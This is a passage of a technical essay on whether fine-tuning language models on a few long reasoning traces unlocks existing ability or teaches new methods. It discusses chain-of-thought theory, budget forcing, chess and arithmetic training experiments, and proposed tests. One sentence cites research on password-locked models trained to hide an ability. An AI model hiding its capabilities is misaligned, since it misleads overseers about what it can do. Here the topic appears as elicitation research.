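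| Tokens written, for an input of length n | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a computer with a very small working memory can solve |
| About n | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading, including the five-card problem |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

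They assume the model's numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. For the positive results, they also assume simplified attention and a slightly more general version of the usual normalisation step. They found no concrete problem for which log n steps would help.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that the gains never run out. If r(n) is a reasonably regular budget of at least n steps, and ε is any number above zero, then

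CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

where CoT(r(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve in about r(n) steps. The symbol ⊊ means that the larger budget solves everything the smaller one does and something more. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can imitate a transformer and vice versa, but the imitation costs extra steps. On its own, this proves only that t⁹ steps are more powerful than t. Le and colleagues narrow the gap by padding inputs with blank symbols. If a slightly larger budget never helped, padding would extend that equality to larger and larger budgets until it contradicted the t⁹ result.

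These theorems have two limits that matter for LIMO and s1. They ignore constant factors, so they don't directly cover a model that writes 19 times as much. They also concern the best possible weights. In the circuit proof, the researchers put the circuit's wiring into the model by hand, and pretraining isn't guaranteed to find similar weights. More tokens help only if the model writes something useful in them. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly.

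### The argument that length only uses what is there

Supporters of unlocking can put their case in Merrill and Sabharwal's notation. Let f be the function that reads a text and produces the next token. Running the model for k steps on a problem x means applying f repeatedly:

f⁰(x) = x,  f^(k+1)(x) = f^k(x) · f(f^k(x))

where the dot means adding a token to the end of the text. A model that fails with k = 800 and succeeds with k = 16,000 has used the same f both times. Someone who can add single digits and carry can add two 50-digit numbers on paper, and we wouldn't say that the paper taught them arithmetic.

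Ye and colleagues reason similarly. In the first version of their paper, they attribute the two-year gap between LIMA and LIMO partly to the time it took for long-reasoning methods to appear. They argue that a single pass of fixed length was enough for chat responses, but that hard mathematics needed the "cognitive workspace" as well as better pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues likewise suggest that Qwen2.5 was exposed to a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, that fine-tuning on s1K merely activates this ability, and that longer thinking then extends it.

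Fine-tuning changes f, which is the weak point in the comparison with paper. The comparison would be fair if fine-tuning only made the model less likely to stop. But the tuned model also writes different things, and a person with plenty of paper can still fail to finish a long proof.

### A thousand steps on course

The opposing view is that managing a long solution is a separate skill, even if the model can already do every step. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, and a single uncorrected mistake makes the final answer wrong. Its chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about one in 23,000. To finish 1,000 steps half the time, the model would have to cut its error rate to about one step in 1,400.

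As in the earlier 50-step example, checking can help a great deal, but it can also do harm. Let r be the chance of getting a step right, c the share of mistakes that the model repairs, and s the share of correct steps that it spoils by doubting them. The chance that a step is right after checking is

q = r(1 − s) + (1 − r)c

| With r = 99% | Right after checking (%) | 100 steps (%) | 1,000 steps (%) |
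|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 99.0 | 37 | 0.004 |
| Repairs 90% of mistakes, spoils nothing | 99.9 | 90 | 37 |
| Repairs 90% of mistakes, spoils 1% of correct steps | 98.9 | 33 | 0.002 |

In the last row, the model catches nearly all of its mistakes and still does worse than a model that never checks. There are 99 correct steps for every wrong one, so even a small tendency to flag correct steps as wrong cancels the benefit. Writing "Wait" more often therefore won't necessarily improve a model, because it also has to distinguish wrong steps from correct ones.

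The 99% figure is only an illustration. Errors do less damage in real solutions, because many steps in a long trace repeat earlier work and some mistakes don't affect the answer.

In Li and Liu's terms, a long solution of this kind lies behind a barrier, and a model that reliably checks its own steps does internally what search or an outside verifier would otherwise do. They count this change as closer to discovery if training altered how the model works through the intermediate steps, but as elicitation if the untuned model already produced such solutions within a practical number of samples.

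### Making a model continue

If the untuned model stops too early, making it continue should recover much of the gain from fine-tuning. Budget forcing, the technique that Muennighoff and colleagues used with s1, controls the length of thinking without further training. To shorten the thinking, they insert the marker that ends it, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model gives its best answer so far. To lengthen it, they block that marker and add the word "Wait" where the model would have stopped. In one example, s1-32B first counts two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

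Of the nine AIME24 problems that s1-32B gained over the untuned model, seven came with fine-tuning and only two with budget forcing. The best score took about 7,300 thinking tokens per problem. The gains levelled off by the sixth time the researchers blocked the end marker, and blocking it too often could send the model into loops. When they blocked the marker twice, adding "Wait" in its place gained one problem on AIME24, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no word gained none. Continuing without a word also lowered the MATH500 score from 93.0% to 90.2%.

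These results come from experiments that started with a model already trained on long traces. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tried something similar on models without that training. After each finished answer to an AIME24 problem, Wu added "Wait" and had the model continue from the whole conversation. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs for most models and two for DeepSeek-V3.

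| Model | Trained on long traces | No "Wait" (%) | One "Wait" (%) | Two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | 13.3 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | No | 15.6 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | 28.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B | Yes | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 |

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct improved from 12 correct attempts out of 90 to 14. Its answer stayed the same about 86% of the time after the first "Wait". Some models, most of all DeepSeek-V3, would output that they were re-checking and then repeat the same solution. Raising the temperature to nearly 2 reduced this repetition but made most of the models much less accurate.

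This is good evidence that LIMO and s1 did more than stop the model from finishing early, but it isn't conclusive. The untuned model's answers rarely exceed 1,024 tokens, so an answer plus two continuations would usually total about 3,000 at most, which isn't near s1's usual length. A different method might also work better, as steering did when Zhu and colleagues used it to make Qwen2.5-7B reflect more.

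### Knowing when to stop

Wu also examined how s1's answers changed with up to seven "Waits". Two problems account for most of the early changes. The model solved only the first with one "Wait" and only the second with two. After the fourth "Wait", its score rose and fell because it kept changing its answer to a single problem. In a simpler illustration, a model first answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, corrects itself after one "Wait", and returns to the wrong answer after the next. Without a way to identify the right answer, a model that thinks longer has as many chances to abandon a correct answer as to find one.

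A long solution can also be a sign that the model went wrong. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled solutions from s1-32B until they had one under a chosen length for every AIME24 problem, then repeated this with other limits. Accuracy tended to fall as they allowed longer solutions. The problems were the same at every limit, so differences in difficulty don't explain the drop. They suggest that in short solutions the model has often taken the right approach from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking.

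The model also has little deliberate control over the length of its reasoning. When the researchers gave it a token limit in the prompt, it couldn't count tokens reliably, even after being trained to. When they gave it a number of steps instead, it wrote longer steps if there were fewer of them, so the total number of tokens stayed about the same.

s1's well-known curve, in which accuracy rises with thinking time, might seem to show that fine-tuning taught the model to use more time. Wu attributes most of the curve to cutting solutions short. Accuracy rises as the limit approaches the length the model would have chosen anyway, and changes little beyond it. Untuned Qwen models have the same kind of curve at shorter lengths. A rising curve therefore isn't evidence of a new skill. But s1 tolerated cuts much better than the untuned models did, and could still give correct answers when only a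 third of its original output remained. Wu's explanation is that long traces are redundant and often reach the answer early. If so, a good part of s1's extra length goes into confirming answers it has already found.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A fairer comparison would give both models the same total number of tokens. If the tuned model writes 16,000 tokens per attempt and the untuned model 800, the untuned model gets 20 attempts. Many short attempts can replace a long trace that is mostly a series of separate tries, as long as the model can identify a correct one, but they can't replace a trace in which each step needs the result of the one before, as with the five cards.

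Pass@k would be a misleading score for such a test, because it counts lucky guesses as successes. Suppose a model can use 1,000 tokens to follow a list of 1,000 card instructions, and can write an order in one token. It can write the new order after every instruction and finish with the right one. It can also guess the final order 1,000 times. One guess will almost certainly be right, but the model has no way to identify it. An equal-token test measures what a model can do alone only if the model chooses its final answer without outside help.

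Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, meets this condition. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled up to 64 answers per question from the untuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and found that voting still scored below s1-32B. If the answers averaged 825 tokens, as they did in Li, Cao and colleagues' test, 64 of them came to roughly 53,000 tokens, several times what s1-32B used. So the untuned model probably lost despite generating more tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues interpret the result as support for sequential thinking over parallel attempts, but it compares two different models and can't separate the effect of length from that of training.

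They also compared the two ways of using tokens within s1-32B itself. Prompting it to use up to 512 steps made it overrun its context window on 12 of the 30 AIME24 problems, and its score dropped sharply. A tree search called REBASE, in which a separate reward model scores partial solutions and directs effort to the better ones, did better than both voting and longer thinking. The token counts leave out the reward model's own computation, so the methods weren't compared at equal compute. The result still fits the idea of a barrier, because the search improved s1's score by judging partial solutions, which s1 evidently didn't do well enough alone.

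A cleaner experiment would give Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and s1-32B the same token budget, test several budget sizes, and let each model use its budget for one long attempt or many short ones. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes how to fix the length of a single attempt exactly, by adding "Wait" until the trace reaches a set number of tokens before letting the model answer.

### With and without a fixed budget

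Because elicitation is defined relative to a budget, whether longer thinking counts as unlocking depends on how many tokens each model gets.

LIMO and s1 reported their main scores without holding output length equal across models, so part of the gain comes from extra computation. It is reasonable to call that part unlocking on problems whose steps the untuned model can already do. We can't tell from the scores how large that part is.

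When both models have the same large budget, extra computation can't explain the difference between them. Results from forced continuation and voting suggest that the untuned model uses a large budget badly, repeating itself or settling on the same wrong answers. On that evidence, fine-tuning taught it to work productively for thousands of tokens, which counts as new learning. This conclusion is provisional because a better prompt or sampling method might get more out of the untuned model with the same budget.

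If the fine-tuned and untuned models get the same small token budget, the fine-tuned model's advantage may disappear or reverse. Wu reports that s1's accuracy falls to zero when the token limit is too low. The untuned model rarely needs more than 1,024 tokens and still solves some of the problems. At a limit well below s1's usual response length, fine-tuning may have created no new ability and may have left the model unable to solve some problems it could solve before.

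## Tests in which the pretraining is known

Only Alibaba knows what Qwen2.5's pretraining corpus contained, so every experiment on the model leaves some doubt about whether fine-tuning taught a skill or unlocked it. Researchers can avoid this doubt by training small models from scratch on text they chose or generated. They then know whether a skill appeared in the corpus, how often and in what form, and they can change one thing and train again. However, these models have at most a few billion parameters and often handle only one kind of problem.

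### A chess model trained in three stages

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters only on chess. Four tokens from an 81-token vocabulary represent each move. In pretraining, the models learned to predict moves in games people had played on Lichess, a chess website. The 54-billion-token corpus contained only moves, with no reasoning, and the researchers removed every game that passed through a position from the puzzles used later.

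They then fine-tuned the models on 33,000 puzzles with reasoning traces. To make each trace, they had a pretrained 200-million-parameter model play out many continuations from the puzzle's position, arranged these as a tree, and wrote out the branches in sequence. The answer, placed after the trace, was the continuation that a verifier such as a chess engine judged best. The lines of play were therefore much like those a pretrained model would already produce, but writing out several before choosing one was new, because game records contain only the moves played.

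The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 62,000 puzzles, and the model got a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

### What pretraining decides

Shen and colleagues ran the later stages from checkpoints that differed in size and in amount of pretraining, 36 combinations in all. They found that a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts moves in games it hasn't seen, forecasts its puzzle score after reinforcement learning. Their formula is

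R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves in one attempt, L is the pretraining loss, and C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning. The function f gives the score at a fixed reference amount of computation, C_ref, and it rises as the loss falls. The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in computation. If g is 0.05, ten times as much reinforcement learning adds five percentage points. The value of g depends on the number of parameters, N, and more strongly on the number of pretraining tokens, T. More pretraining therefore raises both the score at C_ref and the gain from further reinforcement learning.

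Weakly pretrained models didn't catch up with more reinforcement learning. Instead, the rank correlation between pretraining loss and the later score strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 (ignoring its sign). The formula has no maximum score, so it can't hold indefinitely, but the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough for the researchers to estimate one. Across ten of these models, the estimated maximum ranged from 12% to 47% of the puzzles, and a straight-line fit to the pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation.

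This is better evidence for the importance of pretraining than the comparison of Qwen1.5 with Qwen2.5, because here models of the same size differed only in the amount of pretraining. But it doesn't show that the better models could already solve the puzzles, since predicting ordinary games well may be a prerequisite for learning to solve them, as algebra is for calculus.

Later training can also supply some of what pretraining left out. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that general-purpose Qwen and Llama models trained with reinforcement learning levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of chess puzzles. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on specially built chess data before reinforcement learning, and it surpassed leading open reasoning models at chess.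 The two studies aren't directly comparable, but the second suggests that models that level off under one training recipe may improve further under another.

Shen and colleagues found the same relationship between pretraining loss and later scores in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Their result is harder to interpret because 30% of the text came from the corpus used for Olmo 3's mid-training and so probably included long traces.

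### What the later stages add

Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the puzzle answers alone to see what the traces contributed. These models were more accurate in a single attempt than those trained on traces. Among the larger models, however, those trained on traces solved more puzzles within 16 attempts (pass@16), especially hard ones, although each attempt with a trace also uses more tokens and considers several lines of play.

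Part of the loss in single-attempt accuracy came from wrong guesses about the opponent's moves. When the researchers replaced those moves in a trace with the correct ones and let the model continue, it did better. They had also left out an adjustment they meant to make for longer texts. Including it improved the fine-tuned models' scores, especially those of the small models.

Reinforcement learning greatly raised single-attempt accuracy but barely changed pass@16 in the larger models, much as Yue and colleagues found for mathematics. In chess, the researchers could examine the change more closely by estimating the probability of every legal move before and after training. Simple sharpening, the transformation used in power sampling, fit the change in these probabilities only moderately well.

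On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three, but also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred. Shen and colleagues think this mixture explains why pass@16 hardly changed.

They describe correct moves whose probability rose from below 5% as "nearly absent" beforehand, which may overstate how rare they were. A move with a probability of 4% has about a 50% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so making it common would count as elicitation by Li and Liu's definition. But a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row would take about 16,000 attempts on average to solve, so making each move common could turn a practically unsolvable puzzle into a solvable one. The categories describe single positions,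 so they don't show how often this happened. After reinforcement learning, the models considered more alternatives at each point but didn't look further ahead, and they still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves.

### Known steps in longer chains

The skills that a chess puzzle requires are hard to list in full. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating arithmetic problems from networks of quantities. A program turned each network into a story about, for example, animals in a zoo or schools in a city. The number of operations set the difficulty. The researchers pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of these problems and their worked solutions. They counted an attempt as correct only if every step was right, which largely excludes lucky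 guesses.

In one experiment, the pretraining problems had 2 to 10 operations. The model could solve nearly all problems of that length within 128 attempts, but almost none with 15 to 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with problems of different lengths. This training raised single-attempt accuracy on the short problems but never the share solved within 128 attempts (pass@128). Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on the longer ones, by up to 42 percentage points. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations achieved little, because the model almost never earned a reward.

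This is the clearest case so far of a model that had learned the individual steps but couldn't combine them into a long solution. Pretraining had taught it each kind of operation, but in 128 attempts it couldn't solve problems that needed 15 or more operations in a row. After reinforcement learning, it could solve many of them, which counts as learning something new if 128 attempts is the limit for testing what the model could already do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that studies like Yue and colleagues' found no such gain because they tested problems that pretraining already covered well.

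### How much exposure later training needs

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of one story setting appeared in pretraining. Most of the corpus was zoo stories with 2 to 20 operations, and a small share was school stories with only two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at every length. When school stories made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model didn't learn to solve the longer ones, but when they made up 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

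If the shares refer to tokens, 1% is 100 million tokens, more than seven times as many as in LIMO's training set, and the 0.1% that proved insufficient is about 10 million tokens, roughly the size of the s1 dataset.

The threshold also depends on what those tokens contain. In a separate run, school stories again made up 0.1% of pretraining but had the full range of lengths, and the model transferred its skill to them even when reinforcement learning used only zoo stories. A small number of examples is apparently enough for transfer if they cover that range, but not if they are all simple.

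These thresholds may not apply to fine-tuning on traces, which doesn't require the model to succeed by itself first.

Zhang and colleagues left out a separate fine-tuning stage because their pretraining data already consisted of structured solutions. Their closest equivalent was mid-training on worked solutions, mostly to problems with 11 to 14 operations. With equal computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. But the mid-training used up to a billion tokens, far more than a few hundred reasoning traces would contain.

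### Varying the number of examples

No published study seems to have varied the size of a small set of long traces using models whose pretraining is known. Shen and colleagues always used the same 33,000 puzzles. For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models from scratch on public corpora and varied the fine-tuning set from 50,000 to 400,000 mathematics examples. Accuracy on mathematics kept rising with more examples, but even the smallest set was about 60 times the size of LIMO's.

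Their results also show that fine-tuning on many examples didn't make up for missing prerequisites. They fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter models on 100,000 solved problems and tested them on a corrected version of GSM8K. A model that went straight from general pretraining to fine-tuning scored 6.0%. One that first trained on another 50 billion tokens, 42 billion of them from mathematical web pages, scored 21.0%.

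Misra and colleagues used much smaller sets, fine-tuning OLMo-2-1B on between 8 and 256 three-line additions before reinforcement learning. When the sums were wrong, the model scored 69.3% after starting with eight examples, and no larger set did better. When the sums were correct, it scored only 60.9% with eight examples and 69.8% with the best larger set. So a few examples are sometimes, but not always, enough to convey a format. Models deliberately trained to hide an ability provide a reference case of true elicitation. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found that a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while a multiple-choice test required a few hundred.

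A small number of examples can teach a skill that pretraining didn't include, so success after fine-tuning on a thousand examples doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. *ExT* (2025) describes a transformer that controls an excavator. Its developers pretrained it on 150,000 demonstrations of digging and 150,000 of moving the arm, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 demonstrations of dumping, along with 850 of the old ones to prevent forgetting. It learned to dump with a high success rate, whereas a model trained from scratch on the same 1,000 demonstrations failed. However, dumping reuses much of what the model already knew about moving the arm, and controlling an excavator is very different from solving competition mathematics problems.

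Learning theory gives a reason to expect this. *CoT Information* (2025) analyses how quickly errors fall as a learner sees more worked solutions. The intermediate steps help distinguish between rules that would give the same final answer, so each example can teach more than the answer alone. But in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei and Mavromatis (2025) trained transformers on symbolic tasks and found that traces sped up learning but weren't enough for algorithmically harder tasks, such as finding the items two lists have in common.

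### A decisive test for a thousand traces

In a decisive test, researchers would pretrain several copies of the same model on known corpora. One copy would get the full corpus, another would get the corpus without any text on a prerequisite such as modular arithmetic, and a third would get it without any text in which someone checks, doubts or restarts a long solution. The researchers would then fine-tune each copy on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 traces, keeping the number of weight updates the same.

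The table shows what each view predicts for five measurements. It uses the strongest unlocking claim, latent competence, because the weaker ones hardly conflict with the model learning something new.

| Measurement | If the traces unlock competence | If the traces teach a method | Done so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written against teacher-written traces, matched in number and length | Similar gains | A larger gain from the teacher's traces | On other post-trained models, but not on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
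| Coverage at equal tokens, on problems newer than the model | The untuned model solves everything the tuned one does | The tuned model solves problems the untuned one never does | No |
| Gain after removing prerequisite knowledge or long reasoning from pretraining | Removing either one eliminates most of the gain | Removing the knowledge eliminates most of the gain, but removing long reasoning doesn't | Related tests with large fine-tuning sets or reinforcement learning, but not with a few traces |
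| Length of the shortest sufficient update | About as short as a prompt, even for hard problems | Longer when the method is more complicated | For grade-school problems and for reinforcement learning, but not for long traces |
| Transfer to an invented domain | Traces from mathematics help as much as traces from the domain | Traces from the domain help more | No |

The first comparison has to account for how familiar the traces are to the student. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compared traces from several teachers and favoured the teacher whose traces most resembled the student's own. Training on that teacher's traces for easy problems raised the student's score on such problems from 39.4% to 58.4%, but its score on hard problems stayed near zero. The student's own traces are the most familiar to it, so training on them could work as well as training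 on a teacher's traces even if the teacher's contained more to learn.

A teacher's traces can also contain knowledge that the teacher doesn't have. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash wrote traces with the help of specialised chess expertise, and a 4-billion-parameter student then surpassed Gemini at chess puzzles. The fairest test would therefore use traces that the teacher wrote without outside help.

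The coverage test would be the easiest to run on LIMO and s1. Both models are public, and the 2026 AIME took place after their release, so its problems can't have been in their training data or Qwen2.5's. Researchers would also need to check the reasoning behind any rare correct answers.

The most informative test is to remove long reasoning from the pretraining data, because earlier exposure to it is the supposed cause of the gains. If a model pretrained without it still improved as much from a thousand traces as the original model, the traces must have taught it the method. If it improved little, the result would be harder to interpret, since earlier exposure might make the method easier to learn without fully teaching it. Training the same model on more traces would help settle this, because steady improvement would suggest that it was learning the method from them.

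The chess models' pretraining corpus contained only moves, so it had no examples of self-correction. Filtering every such example out of a web corpus would be difficult. Shen and colleagues have released their models, data and code, so another group could fine-tune the models on 10, 100 or 1,000 traces without repeating the pretraining. Zhang and colleagues' generator could support a similar test in arithmetic, with pretraining solutions that contain no mistakes and a few fine-tuning traces that show a mistake and its correction. Small models may not respond to a few traces as a 32-billion-parameter model does, so a positive result would be stronger evidence than a negative one.

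The length of the shortest update is probably the least decisive measurement. Researchers can only find upper bounds on it, and even a short update can teach the model something new if the method it teaches is short.

For the last test, researchers would invent a set of rules after pretraining and state them in every prompt. They would fine-tune one copy of the model on mathematics traces and another on traces from the invented domain. If traces are only a cue to start reasoning, both kinds should work equally well. If they also teach techniques, traces from the invented domain should work better, and their advantage should grow with the number of traces.

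The closest existing result runs in the opposite direction. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) trained models on computer-generated arithmetic problems and tested them on real questions that require combining several facts. Reinforcement learning improved performance on both, but fine-tuning on correct solutions didn't transfer to the real questions. An invented-domain test would also need to check that the reasoning produces the answers. In Dionisopoulos and colleagues' chess experiments, the best-performing model had learned to name the best move directly, and after reinforcement learning its written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose.
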